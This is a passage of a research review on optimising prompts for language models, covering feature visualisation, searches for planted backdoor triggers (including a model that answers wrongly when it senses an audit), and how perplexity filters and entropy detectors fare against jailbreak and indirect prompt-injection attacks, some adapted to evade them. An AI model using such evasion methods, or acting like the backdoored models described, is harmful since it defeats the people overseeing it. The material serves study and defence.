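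The ranking reversed when the searches maximised a feature's average activation over all 36 tokens instead of its peak. Within the same range of cross-entropy, GCG found the stronger prompt for 68.4% of features and EPO for 29.6%. This time GCG had a prompt in the range for 98 features. One possible explanation is repetition. Repeating a word that activates the feature raises the average activation and lowers cross-entropy, so a search could end up in the range without any reward for fluency. Graham and colleagues found a group of GCG prompts that combined low cross-entropy with high average activation, but they preferred the peak as a target.

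EPO also beat the strongest examples from a training corpus on about 95% of features. It beat GPT-4o on 97%, even though GPT-4o received a description of each feature and its top examples. This is consistent with the near tie on Pythia's random directions, because the features are different and a cross-entropy limit of 9 nats is far looser than one of 6, particularly for 36-token prompts, since longer texts normally have lower cross-entropy.

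The best evidence that such prompts improve understanding comes from individual cases. GPT-4o followed a misleading description of one feature, but EPO's prompts showed that the feature responded mostly to the number "1". The corpus examples for another feature suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but the searches reached higher activations with famous people from the past. A description based on the examples alone would have been too narrow.

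### ADAPT: only activation counts

Cardoso and colleagues tested 486 features of Gemma 2 2B, 81 from each of six layers, and scored prompts by activation alone. GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of features, roughly the opposite of ContextBench's result. The two comparisons differ in several ways:

| | ContextBench | ADAPT's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that count | 3 to 9 nats | All |
| GCG | One prompt at a time, three starts | Six independent prompts |
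| EPO | Population of eight, three starts | One population of six |
| Steps | 150 | 50 |
| Prompt length | 36 tokens | 10 for GCG, 8 to 15 for EPO |
| Activation measured at | Any token | The last token |
| More often stronger | EPO (92.4%) | GCG (63.2%) |

In ADAPT's tests, all six GCG searches tried to maximise activation, and only the best result counted. EPO spread its six slots over fluency weights from 0.1 to 15, so most of them traded some activation for fluency, which the score ignored. EPO's slots can also fill up with variants of one prompt, while six separate searches explore six different regions. In ContextBench, GCG had no such variety, and many of its prompts didn't count. In each study, the winning method had a broader search and a favourable way of scoring. Neither study compared the methods with equal numbers of independent searches under both kinds of score.

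Cardoso and colleagues' own method, ADAPT, beat GCG on 70.4% of features, EPO on 78.6% and the beam search BEAST on 84.0%. It begins with 5,000 single tokens and extends the best by beam search in three separate groups. It reserves two places for each group's best prompts, so that variants of one prompt can't take over the population. The remaining places go to the candidates that most improve on their group's previous best, and no group can take more than twice its share.

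ADAPT changes the starting prompts, the proposals and the selection at once, so its win rates don't show which change matters. Cardoso and colleagues' test of GCG's gradient supports one of these changes, mixing gradient-guided swaps with the model's own predictions. Within a shortlist, the gradient's ranking was a poor predictor of which swaps would help. When the researchers drew tokens from the whole vocabulary instead, the helpful ones ranked high more often. The gradient is therefore fairly good at picking a shortlist from the vocabulary, but poor at ordering the tokens within it.

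A fluent starting prompt also seems to help GCG, even though GCG doesn't reward fluency. Cardoso and colleagues restarted GCG on 50 mostly difficult features, using either a prompt written by a language model or a string of random tokens. The written prompt led to higher activation in 62% of comparisons. They had picked these two prompts as the best and worst of six in the main experiment, so the result may depend partly on the particular prompts.

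### Did a penalty make prompts easier to interpret?

In the experiment that comes closest to isolating the effect of the fluency penalty, Cardoso and colleagues found that raising the penalty's weight, λ, from 0.3 to 9 lowered the activations GCG achieved, while a weight of 1 barely changed the interpretability ratings. The raters, one of whom co-wrote the study, gave a prompt 1 for no recognisable pattern and 5 for an obvious pattern that matched the feature's known examples. For GCG without the penalty, activations and ratings correlated at 0.645. Nearly all the prompts that activated a feature more strongly than any known natural text were interpretable, even though they had been optimised without a fluency penalty.

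This is good evidence that a prompt can be readable without being fluent. A list of fragments containing "magnetism" and "magnet" can identify a magnet feature more clearly than a smooth sentence that barely activates it. But the raters already had an explanation of each feature and its strongest examples. Fluency might help more when people have to work out an unknown pattern, which is harder than recognising a known one in gibberish.

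The penalty was also probably mild. The 50 difficult features came from the last three of the six layers, where activations tend to be largest, so a weight of 1 counts for relatively little. Cardoso and colleagues report no ratings for prompts with higher weights, which might have been clearer as text or might have lost the pattern along with the activation.

In a smaller experiment, they used ADAPT to look for prompts that activate two features at once. Adding the two activations would let the search raise one and ignore the other, so they used

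L(t) = [f₁(t)^0.1 + f₂(t)^0.1]^10

Activations of 5 and 5 give a score of 5,120, while 9 and 1 give about 3,260, and 10 and 0 give only 10. For one feature about Marvel films and another about magnets, the search found a prompt containing "Stark magnet". Stark is the surname of a Marvel character, so the phrase clearly combines the two topics, although the rest of the prompt isn't a sentence.

### How "shingles" made a health plan "rash"

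A fluency constraint has more to do when the target is a word that the model should predict, because there are many ways to make a word likely. Graham and colleagues wrote 100 short stories for ContextBench, each with five possible target words, which gives 500 tasks. In one story, a young politician proposes a healthcare plan, and economists judge it to be either "sound" or "rash". The search may change only the middle sentence, which originally described the politician's careful research. The target score is

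f = logit("rash") − logit("sound")

To make the word "rash" more likely, a person would probably make the politician careless. EPO instead produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache." Shingles is an illness that causes a rash, so mentioning it also makes the word more likely. The score does not distinguish the hasty and medical senses of "rash", which share a token, so the search met its target without making the plan any more reckless.

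This sentence is also gibberish, but making it fluent wouldn't solve the problem. The fluent sentence "Half of his advisers were at home with shingles" fits a story about healthcare and might raise the score in the same way. In another story, a man installs new locks and an alarm. EPO added "however" to the end of the sentence, which made "vulnerable" more likely than "secure" without describing any weakness in the house.

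Graham and colleagues checked 20 stories for such shortcuts. The most common was putting the target word into the sentence. EPO and GCG each did this in eight stories, and EPO-Assist, the version that has GPT-4o rewrite candidates, did it in two. EPO used a double meaning once and GCG did so twice. Banning the target word is a simple fix for the first shortcut, and Thompson and colleagues did this when searching for prompts that predict "dog". Double meanings are harder to exclude because researchers would have to think of them beforehand.

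Some shortcuts are informative. If a feature responds to a spelling rather than a meaning, a prompt that exploits the spelling reveals this. The "shingles" sentence likewise shows that a loosely related word can affect the model's prediction, but it doesn't show what would make the model treat a plan as reckless.

GPT-4o did best on the stories, beating EPO on 87.5% of them. It knew the target word and could simply write a suitable sentence. Among prompts in the fluency range of 3 to 9 nats, GPT-4o improved the score by an average of 2.41, which multiplies the odds of the target word against the original one by about 11. EPO improved it by 1.80, which multiplies the odds by about 6. When prompts of any fluency counted, the averages were almost equal, at 2.39 for GPT-4o and 2.40 for EPO. EPO could therefore influence the prediction as strongly as GPT-4o, but often only with text outside the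 range. None of GCG's prompts fell within the range.

### Finding a planted trigger

Someone can train a model to behave normally unless its input contains a particular trigger. An auditor who knows or suspects the bad behaviour can search for inputs that produce it, but the search may find an input other than the planted trigger.

The Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition in 2023, showed how large this gap can be. As *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* describes, the organisers trained Pythia models to produce 100 target texts, each after any of ten triggers. Competitors received all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. One score measured how closely the model's output matched the target. The other, recall, compared the submitted triggers X for a target with the true triggers Y:

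Recall = (1/|Y|) × Σ over y in Y of [maximum over x in X of BLEU(x, y)]

BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1. A standard version of GCG scored 0.068 for producing the targets and 0.109 for recall, while the winning team's improved version scored 0.987 and 0.167. The improved version could produce nearly any target, but its strings were no closer to the true triggers than randomly sampled sentences of a similar kind, which reach a recall of 0.14 to 0.17 by chance.

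A better search would not have closed the gap. When competitors started the search from a true trigger, it could often find a nearby string that scored higher. In the evil twins task, by contrast, no string could score higher than the original prompt. A fluency penalty might favour a natural trigger over higher-scoring gibberish, but the randomly sampled sentences show that naturalness alone is not enough. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the gap grows with model size, but does not test this.

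ContextBench includes ten models with planted triggers. Three of them answer science questions wrongly when the input contains a password of one, two or three words. Graham and colleagues found the one-word password, "flower", in 5.1% of EPO's prompts and 2.5% of GCG's, and neither method recovered the longer passwords. With 50 prompts evaluated per method, the difference is little more than one prompt, which is weak evidence that fluency helps.

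Another model gives wrong answers when a system log suggests that someone is auditing it. GPT-4o compared each of EPO's prompts with three real triggers and picked EPO's as the odd one out every time. Another model prints a hostile sentence after news headlines from July 2023 or later. EPO's prompts for it mentioned Ukraine and the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, but they scored an average of only 1.1 out of 10 for resemblance to such headlines, while GCG's scored 0.

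Some prompts produced the bad behaviour without any trigger. One put a new question before the real one, and the model's answer no longer fitted. Another told the model to name the letters of an alphabet. A fragment about Japanese women and strength also led to wrong answers, for no apparent reason. An auditor who looked only at the answers could mistake any of these for the trigger.

### Changing what the search maximises

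The results improved greatly when EPO targeted a direction in the model's activations. Graham and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input, to recognise the audit trigger. They then ran EPO with the probe's direction as the target. The prompts were much closer to the real trigger and produced wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases. EPO could therefore find suitable text once the score increased as prompts got closer to it. But training the probe required examples of the trigger, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

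Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify triggers without such examples. They considered triggers with a meaning, such as the information that the year is 2028, and assumed that the auditor knows only the bad behaviour. Their methods learn a change to the model's activations that causes the behaviour, then compare that change with known features to see what it represents. The methods identified the triggers in models with simple planted behaviours but failed in more realistic models.

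Part of the difficulty may be that a trigger and its effect involve different features. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Other features could cause the switch without the trigger. If an auditor starts from the behaviour and finds a feature that causes it, a prompt that maximises that feature need not contain the trigger. Maximising a feature that detects the trigger would be more useful, but the auditor would first have to find one.

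Finding text close to the trigger can also help, even if that text doesn't work. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose trigger is the word "deployment" in capitals between two vertical bars. The method's top results included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of them produced the hidden behaviour, but a reader could use them to decide what to try next. By contrast, the winning strings in the Trojan Detection Challenge produced the behaviour but revealed almost nothing about the trigger.

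An auditor may not need the exact trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained several models on the same five-token trigger and tested random selections of its tokens. A single token produced the behaviour about half the time in the smallest model, a Gemma with 270 million parameters. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less sensitive. If a model responds to part of a trigger, a search could improve its score before finding the whole trigger. ContextBench's longer passwords apparently didn't allow this.

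Bullwinkel and colleagues search for triggers without using gradients. Models tend to memorise the examples that planted the trigger, so the researchers give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue, under 510 different generation settings. They collect the character sequences that recur and test each as a possible trigger. A likely trigger makes the model's output more predictable, changes it greatly, and receives little attention from the tokens of the prompt that follows. The method needs no fluency penalty because the candidates come from text the model has memorised, so it can find a trigger made of symbols as readily as an ordinary phrase.

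According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), this method detected 36 of 41 models with a planted fixed response and flagged none of 13 clean ones. When the planted behaviour was writing insecure code, which varies from one reply to the next, it found a working trigger in most of the six models tested. It may miss triggers that depend on context, or models trained not to respond to inputs that almost match the trigger.

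## Perplexity limits on attacks against chat models

The company that runs a chat model can check every prompt before the model answers it, so an attacker often can't choose how natural the text has to be, unlike someone searching for a trigger. A perplexity filter computes a prompt's perplexity and rejects or flags the prompt if it is above a threshold. A search can impose the same kind of limit on its own candidates, but the defender chooses the filter's threshold, which applies to everyone's prompts, including harmless ones.

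The best-studied attack is GCG. It adds a string of tokens to a request that the model would normally refuse, and searches for the string that makes the model most likely to comply. The string is usually gibberish, so a perplexity filter is an obvious defence. *SoK (2025)*, a review of safeguards for chat models, proposes judging these filters by the attacks they miss, the delay they add and the harmless prompts they block. Studies disagree about how many attacks perplexity filters stop, in large part because they allowed the filters to block different numbers of harmless prompts.

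### The first tests

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested the perplexity filter on 20-token strings that GCG had optimised using two open chat models, Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, so all of these requests passed without an added string. They also tested a windowed version, which checked ten tokens at a time.

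Without a filter, the attack success rate was 79% on Vicuna, 96% on Guanaco and 70% on Falcon-7B, but only 12% and 4% on two other models. The whole-prompt filter caught all attacks on four of the five models and 99% on the fifth. The windowed filter caught every attack.

These attacks took no account of the filter. Jain and colleagues therefore also tried an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. They added perplexity to GCG's objective, so that the search minimised

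(1 − α) × L_target + α × L_ppl

Here L_target is low when the model is likely to comply, L_ppl is low when the text is predictable, and α sets how much each counts. Dividing by 1 − α shows that this is an ordinary fluency penalty with weight λ = α / (1 − α), about 0.11 when α is 0.1.

On 100 requests, the success rate fell quickly as α increased. At α = 0.1, nearly all the attacks passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. At that value, the models complied about as often as they did with the bare requests, so the strings were hardly helping. At higher values of α, the models complied even less often.

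Jain and colleagues concluded that GCG couldn't make a string both effective and predictable. They attributed this to the weakness of existing methods for optimising text, and left open whether a better method would succeed. In the evil twins task, the search missed a string that was better on both measures, which supports their caution.

### A stronger search under a fixed limit

Boreiko and colleagues tested their bigram filter, which accepts 99.9% of natural text, with five attacks on ten open models. They used 300 harmful requests and gave every model a system prompt (a standing instruction from the provider) to answer safely. The strongest attack, a random search, combines a fixed template with random token changes and keeps the changes that help.

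The filter reduced the success of ordinary GCG and random search to practically zero. The researchers then adapted all five attacks by making the perplexity limit a hard rule of the search. The table gives the average success rates over the ten models:

| Attack | No limit | Adapted to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
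| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

AutoDAN, PAIR and BEAST are designed to produce fairly fluent text, so the perplexity limit made little difference to them. But random search was several times as successful as any of them, even within the limit. Success therefore depended much more on the strength of the search than on whether the method was designed for fluency.

The averages hide large differences between models. Random search's success rate fell from 82% to 63% on Llama2-7b and from 95% to 80% on Llama3-8b, but only from 97% to 96% on Llama3.1-8b. Very small differences mean little, because the language model that judged whether each attack had succeeded made mistakes. When Boreiko and colleagues compared its judgements with their own on 2,000 responses, it had missed 18% of the real successes and counted 4% of the failures as successes.

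### Why the two studies disagree

Jain and colleagues found that an adaptive attack lost nearly all its effect, while Boreiko and colleagues found that it lost little. Random search is stronger than GCG, but that can't fully explain the difference, because adapted GCG also did much better in the later study. On Vicuna-13b, for example, its success rate fell only from 70% to 60%. GCG's task was easier in the later study, however, because it optimised a separate string for each request, whereas the strings in the earlier study had to work on two models at once.

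The form of the constraint also differed. Unlike a fixed limit, a weighted sum makes the search give up some of its target score for lower perplexity even when the text would already pass the filter. Attacks found this way can therefore be weaker than the filter requires, which makes the filter look stronger than it is.

The threshold probably matters most. When Boreiko and colleagues tightened theirs so that only 95% of natural text passed, random search rarely succeeded more than 25% of the time on Llama2-7b. The threshold in the 2023 study was about as strict, letting through 93.7% of ordinary prompts on average. At similar strictness, both studies found that a filter greatly reduces the success of adaptive attacks.

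This comparison is approximate, because one filter scores pairs of tokens in short windows and the other scores whole prompts with a neural model. The 25% figure may also overstate the filter's effectiveness, because Llama2-7b was the Llama model most resistant to random search, and strings optimised on it under tighter limits still worked on most of the other models the researchers tried them on.

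Boreiko and colleagues also compared types of perplexity, using random search on Llama2-7b and the first 50 requests. Each filter accepted 99.9% of ordinary prompts. The last column gives the median computation per attack relative to an attack on the unfiltered model.

| Filter | Attack success rate | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1 |
| Bigram, windowed | 62% | 1.5 |
| Llama2-7b's own perplexity, windowed | 62% | 6.8 |
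| Llama2-7b's own perplexity, whole prompt | 62% | 6.8 |

The last two rows are not independent, because the researchers reused the attacks from the windowed filter on the whole-prompt filter, and all of them passed. A rate of 62% is 31 successes in 50 requests, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The identical figures therefore don't show that the filters are equally strong.

Researchers disagree about how much security the extra computation provides. Boreiko and colleagues argue that it creates a false sense of security, because researchers with limited compute give up before finding attacks that exist. Jain and colleagues consider limited compute a realistic constraint on attackers, so they value a defence that greatly increases the computation an attack needs. But they also estimate that GCG already needs 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an attack on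 an image classifier. A further sevenfold increase might discourage someone who needs thousands of separate attacks, but probably not someone who needs one.

### What false alarms cost

To measure false alarms, Jain and colleagues ran their filters on harmless instructions from AlpacaEval, a set of test prompts for chat models. On average, 93.71% passed the whole-prompt filter and 91.13% passed the windowed one. At these rates, the first filter would flag about 63,000 of every million harmless prompts, and the second about 89,000.

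The share of instructions flagged depended heavily on which model supplied the perplexities. The whole-prompt filter flagged 2.7% with Falcon and 11.1% with Vicuna, while the windowed filter ranged from 2.5% with ChatGLM to 16.2% with Guanaco. A threshold based on AdvBench may also be too strict for general use, because harmful requests from a single collection are probably more uniform than the prompts people type.

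Even a low rate of false alarms matters when attacks are rare. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 contains a GCG string and a filter catches every one. Among a million prompts, the whole-prompt filter would correctly flag 1,000 and wrongly flag about 63,000, so only 1.6% of the flagged prompts would be attacks. A filter that accepts 99.9% of harmless prompts would wrongly flag about 1,000, so half of the flagged prompts would be attacks.

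Jain and colleagues say that dropping one harmless prompt in ten is untenable. They see more value in passing flagged prompts to another defence, or in using the flags to help identify malicious users. A false alarm then leads to extra computation or a closer look, but the user still gets an answer.

The bigram filter's false-alarm rate varies greatly between languages. Boreiko and colleagues translated their 300 requests into twelve languages, without adding any attack strings, and measured how many the filter rejected:

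| Language | Rejected | Language | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (original) | 0.3% | German | 29.0% |
| Finnish | 68.7% | Spanish | 26.3% |
| Hungarian | 60.3% | Turkish | 17.3% |
| Polish | 52.3% | Russian | 1.0% |
| Czech | 51.7% | Japanese | 0.3% |
| French | 37.7% | Korean and Chinese | 0.0% |

The filter relies on counts of token pairs in a collection that is officially English, so a pair common in Finnish may hardly occur there. Boreiko and colleagues point out that rejection rates were higher on average for languages with many word forms, but this doesn't explain Russian's low rate. One possible reason is that the Llama 2 tokeniser splits Russian, Japanese, Korean and Chinese into very small pieces, so the same pairs recur often. If so, the low rates don't show that the filter can recognise fluent text in those languages. A limit that accepts 99.9% of English text would reject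 about two thirds of Finnish users' prompts if they were like the ones tested.

The subject matter can also cause false alarms. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a Google DeepMind report, that code, web addresses and mathematics may have high perplexity. Mathematical text is often more predictable than prose, but a windowed filter reacts to the least predictable stretch of a text, and a page of mostly predictable formulas can still contain a stretch unpredictable enough to trigger it.

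Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, found that naturally high perplexity in parts of a text can completely hide an attack. They took 21 texts from two classification tasks, one of them spam detection, and compared the perplexity of ten-token windows before and after a BEAST attack. Before the attack, the average for a text ranged from 22,000 to 260,000. The attack raised the highest value in only two of the 21 texts, because the original text usually already contained the least predictable window. They concluded that any threshold would produce many false alarms or many misses, and that the filter could be useful only alongside other defences. The sample is small, but it shows why a threshold that works on short, tidy requests may fail on real emails.

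### Google's tests on Gemini

Google's report is about indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user, such as an email or a calendar invitation. In these tests, the instructions were meant to make Gemini pass on private information, such as the user's passport number. The filter checked the retrieved text, and the researchers set its threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless texts.

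Shi and colleagues tested three attacks against a perplexity filter. Beam Search adds random-looking tokens, while TAP and Actor Critic use language models to write natural text. In early tests, the filter caught 75% of the Beam Search texts aimed at Gemini 1.5 Flash and 69% of those aimed at Gemini 1.5 Pro, but none of the texts from TAP or Actor Critic. The filter needed little extra computation, since a model already computes token probabilities as it processes a prompt.

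The results on Gemini 2.0 were worse. The table gives the success rate of the best text that each attack found:

| Attack | No defence | Filter, attack not adapted | Filter, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | 98.6% | 97.8% | 68.0% |
| Actor Critic | 96.8% | 65.4% | 75.0% |
| TAP | 100% | 99.8% | 62.4% |

The filter hardly affected Beam Search, which is surprising because it caught about 70% of Beam Search's texts in the earlier tests. The difference between the two measures may explain much of this, since the detection rate counts all the texts and the table counts only the best one. If an attack produces ten texts and the filter has a 75% chance of catching each, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.75^10, or 94%. This assumes that the filter's decisions are independent, which they probably aren't, but it shows that a good detection rate may give little protection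 against an attacker who can try several times.

The adapted versions of Beam Search and TAP did worse than the originals. Shi and colleagues suspect that these searches missed attacks that existed because the defended model gave them a less useful signal. An attacker could use the original version instead, so the higher of the two figures is the better estimate of the risk. By that standard, the filter helped only against Actor Critic.

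Other defences did much better. The best adapted attack succeeded only 3.0% of the time against a classifier that is given only the user's request and the model's proposed action, and checks whether they fit. When a warning not to reveal private information was placed after the retrieved text, the best adapted attack succeeded 10.8% of the time. Both defences address what the model is about to do, which matters more here than whether the text looks natural. A drawback of the warning is that users sometimes want the model to share their information.

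For Gemini 2.5, Google also trained the model on examples of such attacks. This reduced Beam Search's success rate in the calendar test from 98.6% to zero, but TAP's only from 100% to 94.6%. The training had stopped the one kind of attack that the filter was designed to catch. Boreiko and colleagues found a possible sign of the same change in Llama3.1-8b. Even without a perplexity limit, successful attacks on it used pairs of tokens that were more common than those in attacks on Llama2-7b, and the researchers suggest that safety training had made it more resistant to gibberish. If newer models generally resist gibberish, a perplexity filter will block fewer attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

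### Attacks that are fluent from the start

People can write a fluent attack without any search, for example by asking a model to play a character who has no rules. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) collected 100 such prompts from more than 40 public sources and tested them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. A perplexity filter flagged nothing in 3,000 trials, even though nobody had adapted the prompts to the filter.

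This result is consistent with the original case for the filter. Pratap and colleagues note that Alon and Kamfonas, who proposed an early version, limited their claims to statistically unusual strings and found that nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000. The harmful part of a role-play request is its meaning, and perplexity doesn't measure harm.

Fluent documents cause the same problem in systems that look up information before answering. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a document designed to disrupt the answers had higher perplexity than a clean one, with 50% being chance. The figure was 55% on one set of general questions and 76% on another, but only 20% on financial questions, where the clean document usually had the higher perplexity and so looked more suspicious.

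### Following uncertainty along the prompt

Some optimised strings are fluent enough to pass a perplexity limit but may still leave a pattern. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look for it in the model's uncertainty about each next token. For position t, this uncertainty is the entropy

Hₜ = −Σᵥ p(v | earlier tokens) × ln p(v | earlier tokens)

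where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Cross-entropy depends on how surprising the actual tokens are, whereas entropy is the average surprise that the model expects before it sees the next one. In "thanks for all the", a model may be confident about the last word. Its entropy at that point is then low, whichever word actually follows.

The detector takes the provider's system prompt as its baseline. It computes the median entropy there and a measure of the spread, and expresses each entropy in the user's prompt as a number of spreads above or below that median, written Zₜ. It then keeps a running total:

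Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ)

The total can't fall below zero, and the detector raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 4 and five consecutive tokens have values of −0.5, 0.5, 1, 2 and 1.5. The total stays at 0 after the first token, then rises to 0.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 5, which triggers the alarm at the fifth. A single value of 3 followed by several of −1 would take the total to 3 and then back to 0. The detector therefore raises an alarm for a long stretch of mild uncertainty but not for one surprising name.

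Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the detector with 1,012 attacks from five methods, including GCG and several that aim for fluency. They also chose 1,012 harmless prompts whose perplexities matched those of attacks from three of the fluent methods, so that whole-prompt perplexity could do no better than chance. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. Across six open models, the new detector scored between 0.77 and 0.85, compared with 0.74 to 0.83 for the best windowed perplexity filter on each model. The advantage was 0.08 on Llama-2-7B but almost zero on Vicuna-7B.

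Entropy was not the main reason for the improvement. On Llama-2-7B, the researchers also kept a running total of how surprising the actual tokens were, the same information that perplexity uses. This scored 0.87, against 0.82 for entropy and 0.74 for the best windowed filter. Token probabilities therefore distinguished many fluent attacks from harmless prompts, but averaging over fixed windows lost much of that information.

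The detector still raises too many false alarms to block prompts by itself. On Llama-2-7B, about 80% of the prompts it flagged were real attacks. Together with the F1 score of 0.82, this implies that it caught about 84% of the attacks and flagged roughly a fifth of the harmless prompts. Those harmless prompts were deliberately difficult, so the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic could be much lower.

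A more practical use is to decide which prompts need a slower check. Alshaalan and Rodrigues simulated a service with 17,297 prompts, of which 724 were attacks, and sent only the suspicious ones to Llama Guard, a separate model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. This avoided 42% of the calls while keeping the F1 score at 0.82, about the same as when Llama Guard checked everything. A windowed perplexity filter in the same role avoided 18%. With the second version of Llama Guard, the figures were 34% and 13.5%.

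None of the attacks in these tests was adapted to evade the new detector, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues warn that an attacker could try to keep changes in entropy small. The bigram filter also looked almost perfect until Boreiko and colleagues adapted the attacks to it.
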